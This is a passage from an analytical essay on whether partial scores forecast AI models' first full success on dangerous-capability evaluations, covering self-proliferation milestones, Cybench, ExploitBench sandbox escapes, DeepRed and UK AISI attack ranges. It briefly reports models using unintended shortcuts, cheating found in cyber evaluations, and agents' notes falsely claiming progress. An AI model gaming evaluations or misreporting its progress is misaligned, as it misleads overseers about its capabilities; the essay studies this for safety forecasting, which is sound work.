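An agent may also be able to skip a step. One of the ten test tasks had a milestone with only twelve possible answers, so an agent that had made no progress could still pass it one time in twelve by guessing. In other runs the agent reached a milestone but the grader did not record it, because the agent failed to submit the result or used the wrong format. In the marathon problem, the designers expected a speed in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour and still got the right answer. Some tasks have little or no planned route.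 Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define milestones for one of their tasks because success depended on how a second language model behaved. The simulated network Zero Energy, described in a later section, has no planned route.

Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of milestones will cover a smaller share of the possible solutions. It should also get worse as agents become more capable, because they can find routes that weaker ones can't. If so, the method's error would grow with each model generation, and a series of estimates would show less progress than the models had made.

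The choice of prepared state can make the estimate too low or too high. On the program-editing task, the agent passed both milestones in 1% of full runs. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and those that did had produced poor solutions. Agents that started from these solutions did badly at the second milestone, which gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose about fortyfold, to 4.3%.

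### Expert help counted in bits

Multiplying success rates is uninformative for milestones that the agent never passes. For these, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generates N possible actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent is getting.

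The method measures this help in bits, the unit of information. Picking the action at position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, so the first action on the list counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6. The estimated probability of success starts at 1 and is halved for every bit, which is the same as multiplying together 1/(i(i + 1)) for each of the expert's choices. If the expert can't steer the model to the end, the last fallback is the probability that the model would produce the human-written solution word for word. That is a lower bound, since it ignores every other solution.

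Højmark and colleagues point out that the expert method assigns at least one bit to every action, however easy. Suppose a task has thirty steps and nearly anything the model suggests would work. The true success rate is close to 100%, but the method gives 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. Adding trivial steps to the end of a task therefore greatly lowers the estimate but barely changes the true success rate.

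The same flaw appeared in the ten test tasks. The agent got repeated doubling right 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, about what eight first choices in a row would give. On the gas-volume problem it estimated 0.2%, though 91% of final answers were correct. Overall, its estimates had little relation to the true rates. The researchers got better estimates by asking the expert how many of ten suggested actions would help and multiplying those shares. This gave 98% for the doubling task, but only 24% for the gas-volume problem.

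A bit count might still be useful for comparing how much help models need, as long as nobody converts it into a probability. The comparison would have to use the same task and the same expert, because another expert might choose differently.

### What Google reported for later models

Google also tested later models on the same tasks. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of smaller models whose weights Google released, gives results for three models on ten tasks with a total of 45 milestones.

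| Model | Tasks finished in a full run | Tasks with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |

All three models are now old, so their weakness is only of historical interest, but the table is more useful as evidence about partial scores. The two partial scores rank the models in the same order, so they seem to measure something real. But the models all scored the same on full runs, so the table can't show whether models with higher partial scores are more likely to finish.

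Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone of two tasks but finished neither task. Low success rates on the individual milestones could explain this. An agent that passes each of three milestones in 3 of 10 runs should finish only 2.7% of full runs, so there is about a three-in-four chance that ten full runs would all fail. The poor match between the prepared states and the agent's own work could also explain the result, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

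The bit counts are too large to read as probabilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro needed about 1,100 bits per task on average, which converts to a chance of success with more than 300 zeros after the decimal point. Between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the bit count fell by 15% while the number of milestones passed rose by more than half. It isn't clear which of these changes, if either, describes how much closer the newer model had come to finishing the tasks.

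No later Gemini scores on these ten tasks seem to be public. In questionnaire answers published by the OECD, Google lists self-proliferation among the risks it tests its models for. But its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results under other headings, such as cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Evaluators elsewhere have continued to measure similar abilities with other tasks, including the UK institute's RepliBench, which a later section covers.

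The Gemini 3 Pro report compares the model's performance on parts of a cyberattack with its performance on whole attacks. Google had a set of 12 hard challenges that each test one bottleneck in an attack. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google expected this set to become too easy, so it commissioned 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. The results show that a model can solve nearly all of a set of bottleneck tests and still complete no simulated attacks. However, the new challenges are harder and cover more kinds of attack, so the gap doesn't show that the model had every necessary skill and failed only to combine them.

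### When failures erase progress and when they don't

The estimates so far concern a single full run. Someone who misuses a model can try many times, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out in October 2026 how the risk then depends on what a failed attempt costs. Suppose a task has k milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability p per attempt, and it makes B attempts in total, where an attempt means one try at one milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, then

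P(finish) ≈ B × pᵏ

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, then

P(finish) ≈ (B × p)ᵏ / k!

In the first case the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can begin at about B different points, and each has a probability of pᵏ. In the second case any k successes among the B attempts are enough, and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to place them. (The formulas hold when p is small and there are many attempts, but not so many that success becomes likely.)

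With four milestones, a success rate of 0.1% at each and 100 attempts, the first formula gives a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and the second about 1 in 240,000. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first figure but multiplies the second by sixteen.

The researchers' earlier example, in which the risk stays within a 1% limit for 169 attempts if failures erase progress but for only 10 if they don't, is based on the forty failures on "Implement paper". An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone would still fail all forty runs 2.5% of the time, so at 97.5% confidence the failures can't rule out an agent that good. The figure of 169 comes from a simple formula, and a computer search through all the combinations of success rates that fit the forty failures raised it to 185. If the task has a single save point halfway through, the limit holds for 20 attempts under the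 researchers' general formula.

For many tasks, it is more realistic to assume that an agent keeps its progress. An agent that has downloaded the rainfall file doesn't lose it when the averages come out wrong. An intruder keeps the access they have gained unless a defender notices and revokes it. Ten attempts at a single step is also very few, since an agent may make that many in one run.

When progress persists between attempts, an evaluator has no realistic hope of collecting enough failed runs to rule out success by a determined user. For a four-milestone task, a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts would take about 1,200 failed test runs if failures erase progress, and about 16 million if they don't. The researchers also showed that when the acceptable risk is very low, an evaluator with a limited number of runs should focus on the stretches between save points that the agent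 would still rarely complete within the budget, dividing almost all the runs equally among the milestones in those stretches.

All these numbers depend on assumptions that the tests don't check. One is that the agent can't take another route or skip a milestone, and this assumption failed in the experiments with GPT-4o. Another is the transport assumption, that the agent's chance of success from a prepared state matches its chance from the same state in real use, whatever happened earlier. An agent that learns from its failures would violate this, because its tenth attempt could be better than its first.

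A shared cause of success would also violate the independence assumption, and the error is larger when success is rare. If one user in 20 has instructions that get the agent past both milestones of a task, and everyone else passes neither, the true success rate is 1 in 20, but multiplying the milestone rates gives 1 in 400. Some dependence of this kind seems normal for agents. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) examined runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that errors at different steps were related.

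### From an estimate to a forecast

The milestone method can give a good estimate of how often a particular model finishes a task if the task has essentially one route and the prepared states resemble those the agent reaches by itself. When other routes exist, the estimate is better treated as a rough lower bound. A developer arguing that a model is safe needs an upper bound, but the method usually errs by underestimating success, which makes the model look safer than it is.

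Even a perfect estimate would describe only the model tested. To forecast the next model's success rate, an evaluator would have to measure each step in several successive models, extend the trends and multiply the predicted rates. The forecast would depend most on the bottleneck step, where ten runs give the least information. Suppose the success rate at that step rises from 0.1% in one model to 5% in the next. The second model is fifty times as likely to finish the task, but it would still fail all ten runs at that step about 60% of the time, and the evaluator would then record zero successes for both models. The evaluator would need about 60 runs at that step for a 95% chance of seeing the second model succeed at least once.

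Google does use test scores to look ahead, but more crudely. It sets "alert thresholds", scores at which a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next scheduled assessment. Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the threshold for cyberattacks, and that Gemini 3 Pro also crossed it in November 2025 but remained below the dangerous level. Google kept safeguards in place in response, which may be all that a company needs from such a threshold. But the threshold doesn't provide a date, and experts judge the dangerous level by real-world harm, so these reports can't show how well a partial score predicts the first full success.

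The self-proliferation tasks could have shown whether partial progress forecasts full success, because Google counted both the milestones passed and the tasks finished. Between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, milestones passed rose from 16 to 25 of 45, while tasks finished stayed at zero. Whether that rise was a useful warning depends on when a later model first finished one of the tasks, and Google does not appear to have published that result.

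## Capture-the-flag suites with partial credit

Google's published results on self-proliferation stop before any model finished a task, but the record for capture-the-flag suites is longer. Researchers published detailed partial scores for one suite, Cybench, in 2024, and by early 2026 a model could solve every Cybench task that the model's developer tested.

### Guided and unguided runs

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gathers 40 tasks from four professional competitions. It lists a first-solve time for each task, which is roughly how long the fastest human team took. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours and measure difficulty independently of how AI models perform.

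Eight models attempted every task once in each of two modes. In an unguided run, the agent gets a short description and some files, and has 15 actions to find the flag. In a guided run, it answers about four questions per task, the last of which asks for the flag. It has five actions and one answer for each question.

The two modes give three scores. The unguided score is the share of tasks the agent solves without questions. The guided score is the share of flags it captures in guided runs. The subtask score is the share of all of a task's questions that it answers correctly, averaged across tasks.

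In a task called MOTP, the questions give the agent a plan that it would otherwise have to make itself. The flag is behind a login page that requires one-time passwords. An unguided agent has to suspect that some file reveals a login, that the password check has a flaw, and that it needs both. In the guided run, the first question is which file contains the login details, and the second is which file contains the flaw. From these questions, the agent learns that both exist and in what order to look for them, but it still needs the skill to find and use them.

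Guidance helped only slightly. Across all eight models, agents captured 31 of a possible 320 flags without guidance and 35 with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured seven without guidance and six with it. On the hardest task, the questions pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out. The models therefore struggled with more than deciding what to do next, although the limit of five actions on the final question may have offset some of the benefit of guidance.

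An agent can also capture the flag without answering the earlier questions correctly. GPT-4o captured the flag in a task called "Primary Knowledge" with a subtask score of one in five, so it had missed at least three of the four questions leading up to the flag. Multiplying success rates on such questions would therefore not give a sensible estimate of success on the task.

### Do the scores rank models alike?

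| Model | Unguided score | Guided score | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

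The subtask and guided scores rank the models in roughly the same order as the unguided scores. The rank correlation with the unguided scores is 0.83 for the subtask scores and 0.67 for the guided scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. With one attempt per task, capturing a single flag by luck raises a model's score by 2.5 points, which is enough to change its place in the middle of the table.

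The biggest mismatch between subtask scores and flags captured is for o1-preview, which had the highest subtask score but captured fewer flags than GPT-4o in both modes. Part of the reason is that o1-preview submitted answers to 78% of the questions, while GPT-4o submitted answers to only 49%. Their submitted answers were right about equally often (60% for o1-preview and 58% for GPT-4o), so the gap between their subtask scores came mostly from how often each model submitted an answer within five actions. That may or may not have much to do with hacking ability.

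The guided score also depends on the scaffold. When Zhang and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet work in a continuous terminal session and counted the best of three attempts, its guided score rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, while its subtask score fell from 51% to 49%. Both of GPT-4o's scores fell with the same change.

A later test gave some of these models a much larger budget. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) ran Cybench as part of a joint evaluation with its British counterpart (UK AISI), mainly to assess an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model got ten unguided attempts per task, with up to 100 messages per attempt (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The agents also had extra tools, including a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code. The testers had also fixed bugs in some tasks.

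Under these conditions, o1-preview succeeded in 25.8% of attempts, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%, and a slightly later version of GPT-4o in 19.0%. The models ranked in the same order by subtask score in Cybench, but o1-preview had the lowest unguided score of the three. The top two success rates are nearly identical, and three models are a very small sample. Still, the subtask scores were right to suggest that o1-preview could do better than its unguided score implied.

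### Which tasks fell next

The eight models in the original study solved 8 of the 40 tasks unguided, all with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less. Models in the US AISI test solved 7 more. OpenAI's o1 solved another 3 in December 2024, in a second joint evaluation by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), again with ten attempts of up to 100 messages. If subtask scores forecast success on particular tasks, these ten additional tasks should have had high subtask scores in the original study.

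| Task | Human first-solve time | Best subtask score of any model in the original study | First unguided success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 4 min | 1/3 | US AISI's first test |
| Glacier Exchange | 9 min | 3/4 | US AISI's first test |
| Missing Bits | 9 min | 4/6 | US AISI's first test |
| Crushing | 20 min | 1/4 | US AISI's first test |
| Back to the Past | 32 min | 1/4 | US AISI's first test |
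| MOTP | 52 min | 4/5 | US AISI's first test |
| Delulu | 75 min | 0 | US AISI's first test |
| Noisy CRC | 36 min | 3/4 | o1 |
| Permuted | 42 min | 4/6 | o1 |
| Partial Tenacity | 65 min | 3/4 | o1 |

Overall, subtask scores did not predict which tasks would be solved next. When one of these ten tasks is paired at random with one of the 22 that stayed unsolved, the solved task has the higher average subtask score only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. It has the shorter human first-solve time 91% of the time. In 2024, the time the fastest humans took would therefore have been a far better predictor than subtask scores.

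"Delulu" is the clearest case of partial credit failing to forecast success. None of the original eight models answered any of its questions correctly, yet all four models in the first US AISI test solved it at least once in ten attempts, and o1 solved it every time. Among the tasks that the original eight had not solved, "Labyrinth Linguist" had the highest average subtask score, but it was still unsolved at the end of 2024.

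The two groups of newly solved tasks need separate explanations, though. Zhang and colleagues had already tested the models that solved the seven tasks in the first group, but the number of attempts, the length of each run and the tools had changed. US AISI found that cutting the message limit back to 15 significantly lowered every agent's success rate. A subtask score measured with few actions and no decompiler is weak evidence of what the same model can do with more actions and a decompiler, especially on tasks like "Crushing" that consist of reverse-engineering a program.

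Subtask scores look like better predictors for the three tasks that o1 newly solved, where the model was new but the test conditions stayed much the same. After the first US AISI test, 25 tasks remained unsolved. On nine of them, o1-preview had answered at least two-thirds of the task's questions in Cybench, and all three of o1's new successes came from those nine. If o1 had solved three of the 25 at random, the chance of all three being among the nine would have been about 4%. The two-thirds cut-off fits the results in hindsight, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Human first-solve times predicted these successes just as well, since the same three tasks were among the nine that humans had solved fastest.

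Five tasks were on both lists, and o1 solved three of them. This is weak evidence that partial scores are most useful when they come from the direct predecessor of the model being forecast and are combined with an independent measure of difficulty.

In the main experiment, MOTP was the only task on which a model captured the flag with guidance but none did without it. A model solved MOTP without guidance in the next test, so guided success produced no false positives. However, models also solved six other previously unsolved tasks on which none had captured the flag even with guidance. GPT-4o, which had captured MOTP's flag with guidance, failed the task in all twenty of its unguided attempts across the two US AISI tests. A model can evidently fail many times to find a plan that it could carry out if given one.

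### From a few tasks to all of them

After 2024, developers mostly reported the unguided score. In the table below, the figures up to September 2025 come from TakeoverBench, a website that copies them from the Cybench leaderboard. The last two figures come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | Unguided score |
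|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% |

The score hardly moved for eight months, then rose from 20% to 100% over the next twelve months. Someone who extrapolated from the first two rows would have expected saturation decades later.

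The scores in the table were not all measured the same way. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks for its latest figures because of problems with its test infrastructure, and it averaged over up to 30 attempts per task. Such differences may explain part of the rise from 55% to 89%. Sources also disagree about Opus 4.6. According to AI World, its score of about 100% meant at least one success in 30 attempts, a much easier standard than succeeding every time. In both accounts, Mythos Preview then solved every task on every attempt. Other developers were further behind, if the 39% that LLM Stats' *CyBench* page lists for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking is comparable.

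Even with five tasks left out, models must have solved at least 17 of the 22 tasks that were unsolved at the end of 2024. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the forecast period. "Labyrinth Linguist" looks like a false alarm over three months, but perhaps not over two years. Over two years, though, models solved nearly every task, including most of those with low subtask scores, so a high score no longer distinguished the tasks that models would solve.

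The more important test would be whether average subtask scores rose before the unguided score rose sharply in 2025. Nobody seems to have published the numbers needed to tell. Cybench's leaderboard has a column for subtask scores, but the task-by-task data with partial credit on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page cover only eight models, the same number as the original study. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had answered 70% of the subtask questions in early 2025, when its unguided score was still 20%, that would have been a useful warning, but at 45% the partial score would have been as flat as the full one. The experiment would have been inexpensive, and developers could still run it on any old models they have kept.

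### A suite with graded levels

Harder suites have since replaced the earlier ones, and some give partial credit. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Its five levels of success are reaching the faulty code, making it crash, gaining some control inside a protective enclosure called a sandbox, getting out of the sandbox, and finally running commands of the agent's own choosing.

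Eight publicly available models and Mythos Preview attempted these tasks. Most of the public models could make the software crash. Four of them reached the third level, and none got out of the sandbox. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 of the 41 flaws.

The one stronger model in the test reached both the fourth and fifth levels, though an evaluator who had seen only the public models' results might reasonably have expected one model to reach the fourth before a later one reached the fifth. This compares models from about the same time, so it can't establish how much warning Anthropic had during development. It does show that the number of levels remaining may be a poor guide to how many model releases it will take to complete them. Escaping the sandbox could be the bottleneck, with the remaining steps comparatively easy.

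### DeepRed and the reliability of automated judges

Cybench can mark its questions automatically because each has a short correct answer. But to count milestones in a full run, someone has to read the log and decide what the agent achieved. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tried to automate this in DeepRed, the suite of ten tasks on which the best model they tested averaged 35% of checkpoints.

In DeepRed, the agent works from one virtual computer and attacks another over a private network. Each task comes from a public website, and hobbyists have published write-ups of how to solve it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues turned each write-up into an ordered list of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining initial access to the target. After a run, one language model summarizes the log, and a second model uses the summary to decide which checkpoints the agent passed.

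To test this, two of four human raters independently marked each of 60 logs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), averaged 0.78. The best of twelve pairings of summariser and judge, with Gemini 3 Flash summarising and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging, reached 0.72 with the humans.

If agents pass 20% of checkpoints, a kappa of 0.72 corresponds to disagreement on about 9% of all checkpoints, compared with about 7% between two humans. That is good enough for comparing models whose averages are far apart. It is less reassuring for a forecaster who wants to know whether any run passed the second-to-last checkpoint, because one wrong mark there would matter a great deal and the overall kappa mostly reflects agreement on easier cases.

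The figure of 0.72 is also probably a little optimistic, since the researchers picked the best pairing using the same logs. Agreement also depended heavily on the summariser. With Grok 4.1 Fast as the summariser, all four judges agreed with humans less often than chance would predict, presumably because the summaries dropped or garbled the evidence. The summaries also draw on the agent's own notes about its progress, so an agent might receive credit if its notes wrongly report success. An evaluator who changes the summariser between two model generations could easily mistake the resulting change in scores for progress.

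Agents passed an average of 10% of checkpoints on the hardest task and 25% on the easiest. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe in words where runs stopped but give no count for each checkpoint. After early scouting, some agents got in as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to gain full control of the machine, which the final flag required. Others repeated a failing command, started over, or lost results they had not saved. Agents did better on tasks that followed a familiar pattern, from a weakness in a website to full control, than on those with an unusual first step.

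These descriptions suggest that weak planning and persistence held the agents back more than gaps in technical knowledge. But without counts of where runs failed, it is unclear whether most stopped at the same step or at many different ones, and the forecast depends on which. If most had stopped at the step from ordinary user access to full control, a modest improvement there could have sharply increased the number of flags captured.

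### Why a cheap sample can't stand in for the strongest models

DeepRed is limited evidence that agents in April 2026 were still far from capturing the flag, even on tasks of low to moderate difficulty, because the researchers excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens.

That cap removed the strongest models of the month. A commenter in an online discussion of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview quoted the model's prices as $25 for input and $125 for output, five times the prices of Anthropic's Opus models. Opus would therefore have cost $25 for output and also been above the cap. By then Opus 4.6 had already saturated Cybench, and Mythos Preview soon completed a simulated attack on a whole company network in the UK institute's tests.

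The result for cheap models is weak evidence about these expensive ones, which may already have advanced from completing 35% of checkpoints to capturing a flag. The shared scaffold adds uncertainty because it may have suited some models better than others. DeepRed would be more useful for forecasting how long cheap and openly available models take to catch up with the best models. A full sweep of the ten models costs only about $70, so someone could repeat it every few months and record when checkpoint scores rise and when a model first captures a flag.

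### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind uses early indicators in its alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is meant to be crossed before a model reaches the dangerous level. Gemini 2.5 Pro was apparently the first Gemini model to cross it, in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro was still below the dangerous level that November. Given the alert's purpose, this delay isn't much of a criticism, though strict scoring would count the first alert as a false alarm.

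The skill tests behind the alert are now less useful as a warning. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the maximum on Google's tests of single bottlenecks, but it finished none of the simulated attacks that Google commissioned next. The alert can therefore stay on indefinitely without indicating whether the full level is one release away or five. Google could measure further progress by counting the milestones that models reach within the simulated attacks.

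## The UK institute's company and industrial network ranges

AISI counts how many steps models complete in whole simulated attacks. It kept using the same simulations while models went from never finishing an attack to finishing most of the time, so its results are close to a direct test of whether step counts predict full success.

### How the ranges work

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from scouting to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The other range, "Cooling Tower", combines ordinary IT systems with industrial control equipment. According to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the security company helped design and build AISI's ranges.

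The designers planted a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal, so a list of steps describes these ranges better than it would a network like Zero Energy, which has no planned route. Neither range has active defenders or security software, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that finishes "The Last Ones" can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. These easy conditions matter less for testing forecasts if the forecasts are about finishing the range, not attacking a real company.

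The full budget is 100 million tokens per run, but AISI didn't test every model equally. In the April 2026 results, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs at the full budget. Some older models had only five, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got more than 10 million tokens. The budget affects when an evaluator first sees a success, because AISI found that no model could finish "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no full completions, even for Mythos Preview.

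More tokens would probably not have helped the oldest models much. In AISI's chart of steps against tokens, models like GPT-4o level off early, while the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### Results by model

The table combines AISI's posts with two other sources. The Kimi K3 result and the average for GLM-5.2 come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Claude Opus 5 result comes from onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*, which cites Anthropic's documentation. A dash means these sources give no numerical average.

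| Model | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | results in May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
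| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | – | 8 of 10 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is inferred from GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps, because AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the two models level on this range.

By the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished the range. UK AISI and CAISI report that the best of them finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and that the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

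Completing the range was also fairly cheap. AISI reports that a full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. If Mythos Preview used tokens in the same mix at five times the price, a run would have cost about $425. With three successes in ten runs, its expected cost per success would have been about $1,400.

Some of the recorded steps may reflect shortcuts instead of the intended skill. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

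### What the complete runs did to the average

The average rose from 16 steps with Opus 4.6 to 22 with the first version of Mythos Preview. Most of the increase came from the three runs that finished, so the typical run improved by less than six steps.

Ten runs with an average of 22 steps make 220 steps. If each of the three complete runs counts as 32 steps, the seven unfinished runs account for the remaining 124, an average of 17.7. (Because 22 is rounded, the true average for the unfinished runs could be anywhere from 17.0 to 18.4.) If all ten runs had averaged 17.7 steps, the increase over Opus 4.6 would have been only 1.7 steps, so the complete runs added the other 4.3.

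This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview, because it leaves out the model's three best runs but none of Opus 4.6's. If Opus 4.6's three best runs had each reached step 22, its other seven would have averaged 13.4, more than four steps behind Mythos Preview's unfinished runs. AISI's posts don't list where each run ended, so the true gap is unclear. Still, a typical unfinished run by Mythos Preview stopped not far beyond the average for Opus 4.6, and three others reached the end.

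Comparing these results with what 32 equally hard steps would produce can show whether some steps were much harder than others. If all the steps were equally hard, an agent's average step count would determine how often it finishes. The last row of the next table assumes that the strongest US models, which averaged 28.5 steps, are the two that finished 6 and 7 of their 10 runs.

| Model | Average steps | Finish rate if all steps were equally hard | Actual finish rate | Average of unfinished runs |
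|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 8% | 0% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0% | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 10% | 15.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 46% | 30% | 17.7 |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | 80% | 65% | 22 |

Every model finished less often than would be expected if every step were equally hard. With so few runs, chance could explain any one of these shortfalls, but it is less likely to explain all five. The most likely explanation is that the early steps are fairly easy for agents and most of the difficulty comes later. The averages don't show whether that difficulty comes from one very hard step or several moderately hard ones.

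Even a list of stopping points might not show why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could mean either that the model lacked the skill for a particular step or that it couldn't sustain a long plan. Prepared-state tests could help separate these causes. If an evaluator started GLM-5.2 afresh just before step 12 and it still failed there, a lack of skill at that step would be the more likely cause.

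### How much warning "The Last Ones" gave

Average step counts rose before the first complete run. Opus 4.5 averaged about 11 steps in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, on 7 April. A warning threshold set at a third of the steps would have given about five months' notice, and one set at half would have given about two. Among the Anthropic models that AISI tested on the range, Mythos Preview came directly after Opus 4.6, which had reached halfway.

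This counts as a useful warning if the stated period is six months or more. Whether it was useful in practice depends on who had the scores and when. AISI's blog index dates its comparison of seven models on the two ranges to March 2026. Anyone who learned the scores from that post had at most about five weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic must have had the model for some time before announcing it, so those readers had even less time before the ability first existed.

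A developer can give others more time by holding back a finished model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), so the model's first complete run served as the warning for everyone without access to it.

A forecaster could have estimated the date by extending the trend in the average, which had risen by five steps in the three months to February. At that rate, it would have reached about 19 in April. If the 32 steps were equally hard, an average of 19 would mean that about a third of runs finish, close to the 3 in 10 that AISI observed.

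This success depends heavily on hindsight. The calculation uses two data points, one of them inferred, and it also implies that Opus 4.6 should already have finished about two of its ten runs. More importantly, the average gave no reason to treat the steps as equally hard. If step 20 had required something that no model could do, the average could have kept rising towards 19 without any run finishing. The forecast works only for someone who already knows that the remaining steps are within reach, which a step count can't show.

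The date of the first success is uncertain because ten runs can easily miss a rare event. An agent that finishes 10% of the time would fail all ten runs 35% of the time. Opus 4.6 might therefore have already been able to finish the range occasionally in February, when it averaged 16 steps, in which case the lead time was zero. This is more plausible because Kimi K3 averaged only one step more and finished once.

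### "Cooling Tower"

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT sections of "Cooling Tower" and could not complete the range. AISI later reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah dates that post to 13 May, about five weeks after the model was announced. GPT-5.5 had not completed "Cooling Tower".

AISI's two posts on Mythos Preview give no average step count for "Cooling Tower", so outsiders could not have tracked partial progress on it. They knew only roughly where the first version had stopped. The score could jump from low to complete once an agent got past the obstacle, as in the ten-step example with its bottleneck at the start.

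The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of "Cooling Tower", but it had just finished a 32-step attack on an ordinary company network in 3 of 10 attempts. That gave some indirect warning, because it made it reasonable to guess that the IT sections wouldn't stop such a model for long. The industrial part might still have stopped it for years, and nobody had evidence either way.

The May result shows it did not. Since the newer version finished 30% of all its runs, it must have passed the industrial part in at least 30% of the runs that got that far. The earlier version may have had the same skill. A prepared-state test in April that started the earlier version just past the IT sections would have shown whether one obstacle or several kept it from finishing the range.

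Part of the jump could be luck. If AISI also gave the first version ten attempts and both versions were equally good, there would be an 11% chance that all three successes in the twenty runs came from the newer version. On "The Last Ones", the newer version finished 6 runs and the older one 3. Two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version did better on both ranges, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than either result alone.

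On this evidence, "Cooling Tower" is closer to a missed warning than a useful one, though AISI may have seen step counts it didn't publish. The first version's failure could also have given at most five weeks' warning, which is the time between the two results.

### The first open-weight model to finish

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a second sequence on the same range. They also matter more for misuse in one respect, because nobody can reliably impose safeguards on them or take them back after release. Developers of closed models can monitor users and withdraw access, and UK AISI and CAISI had to switch off the US closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

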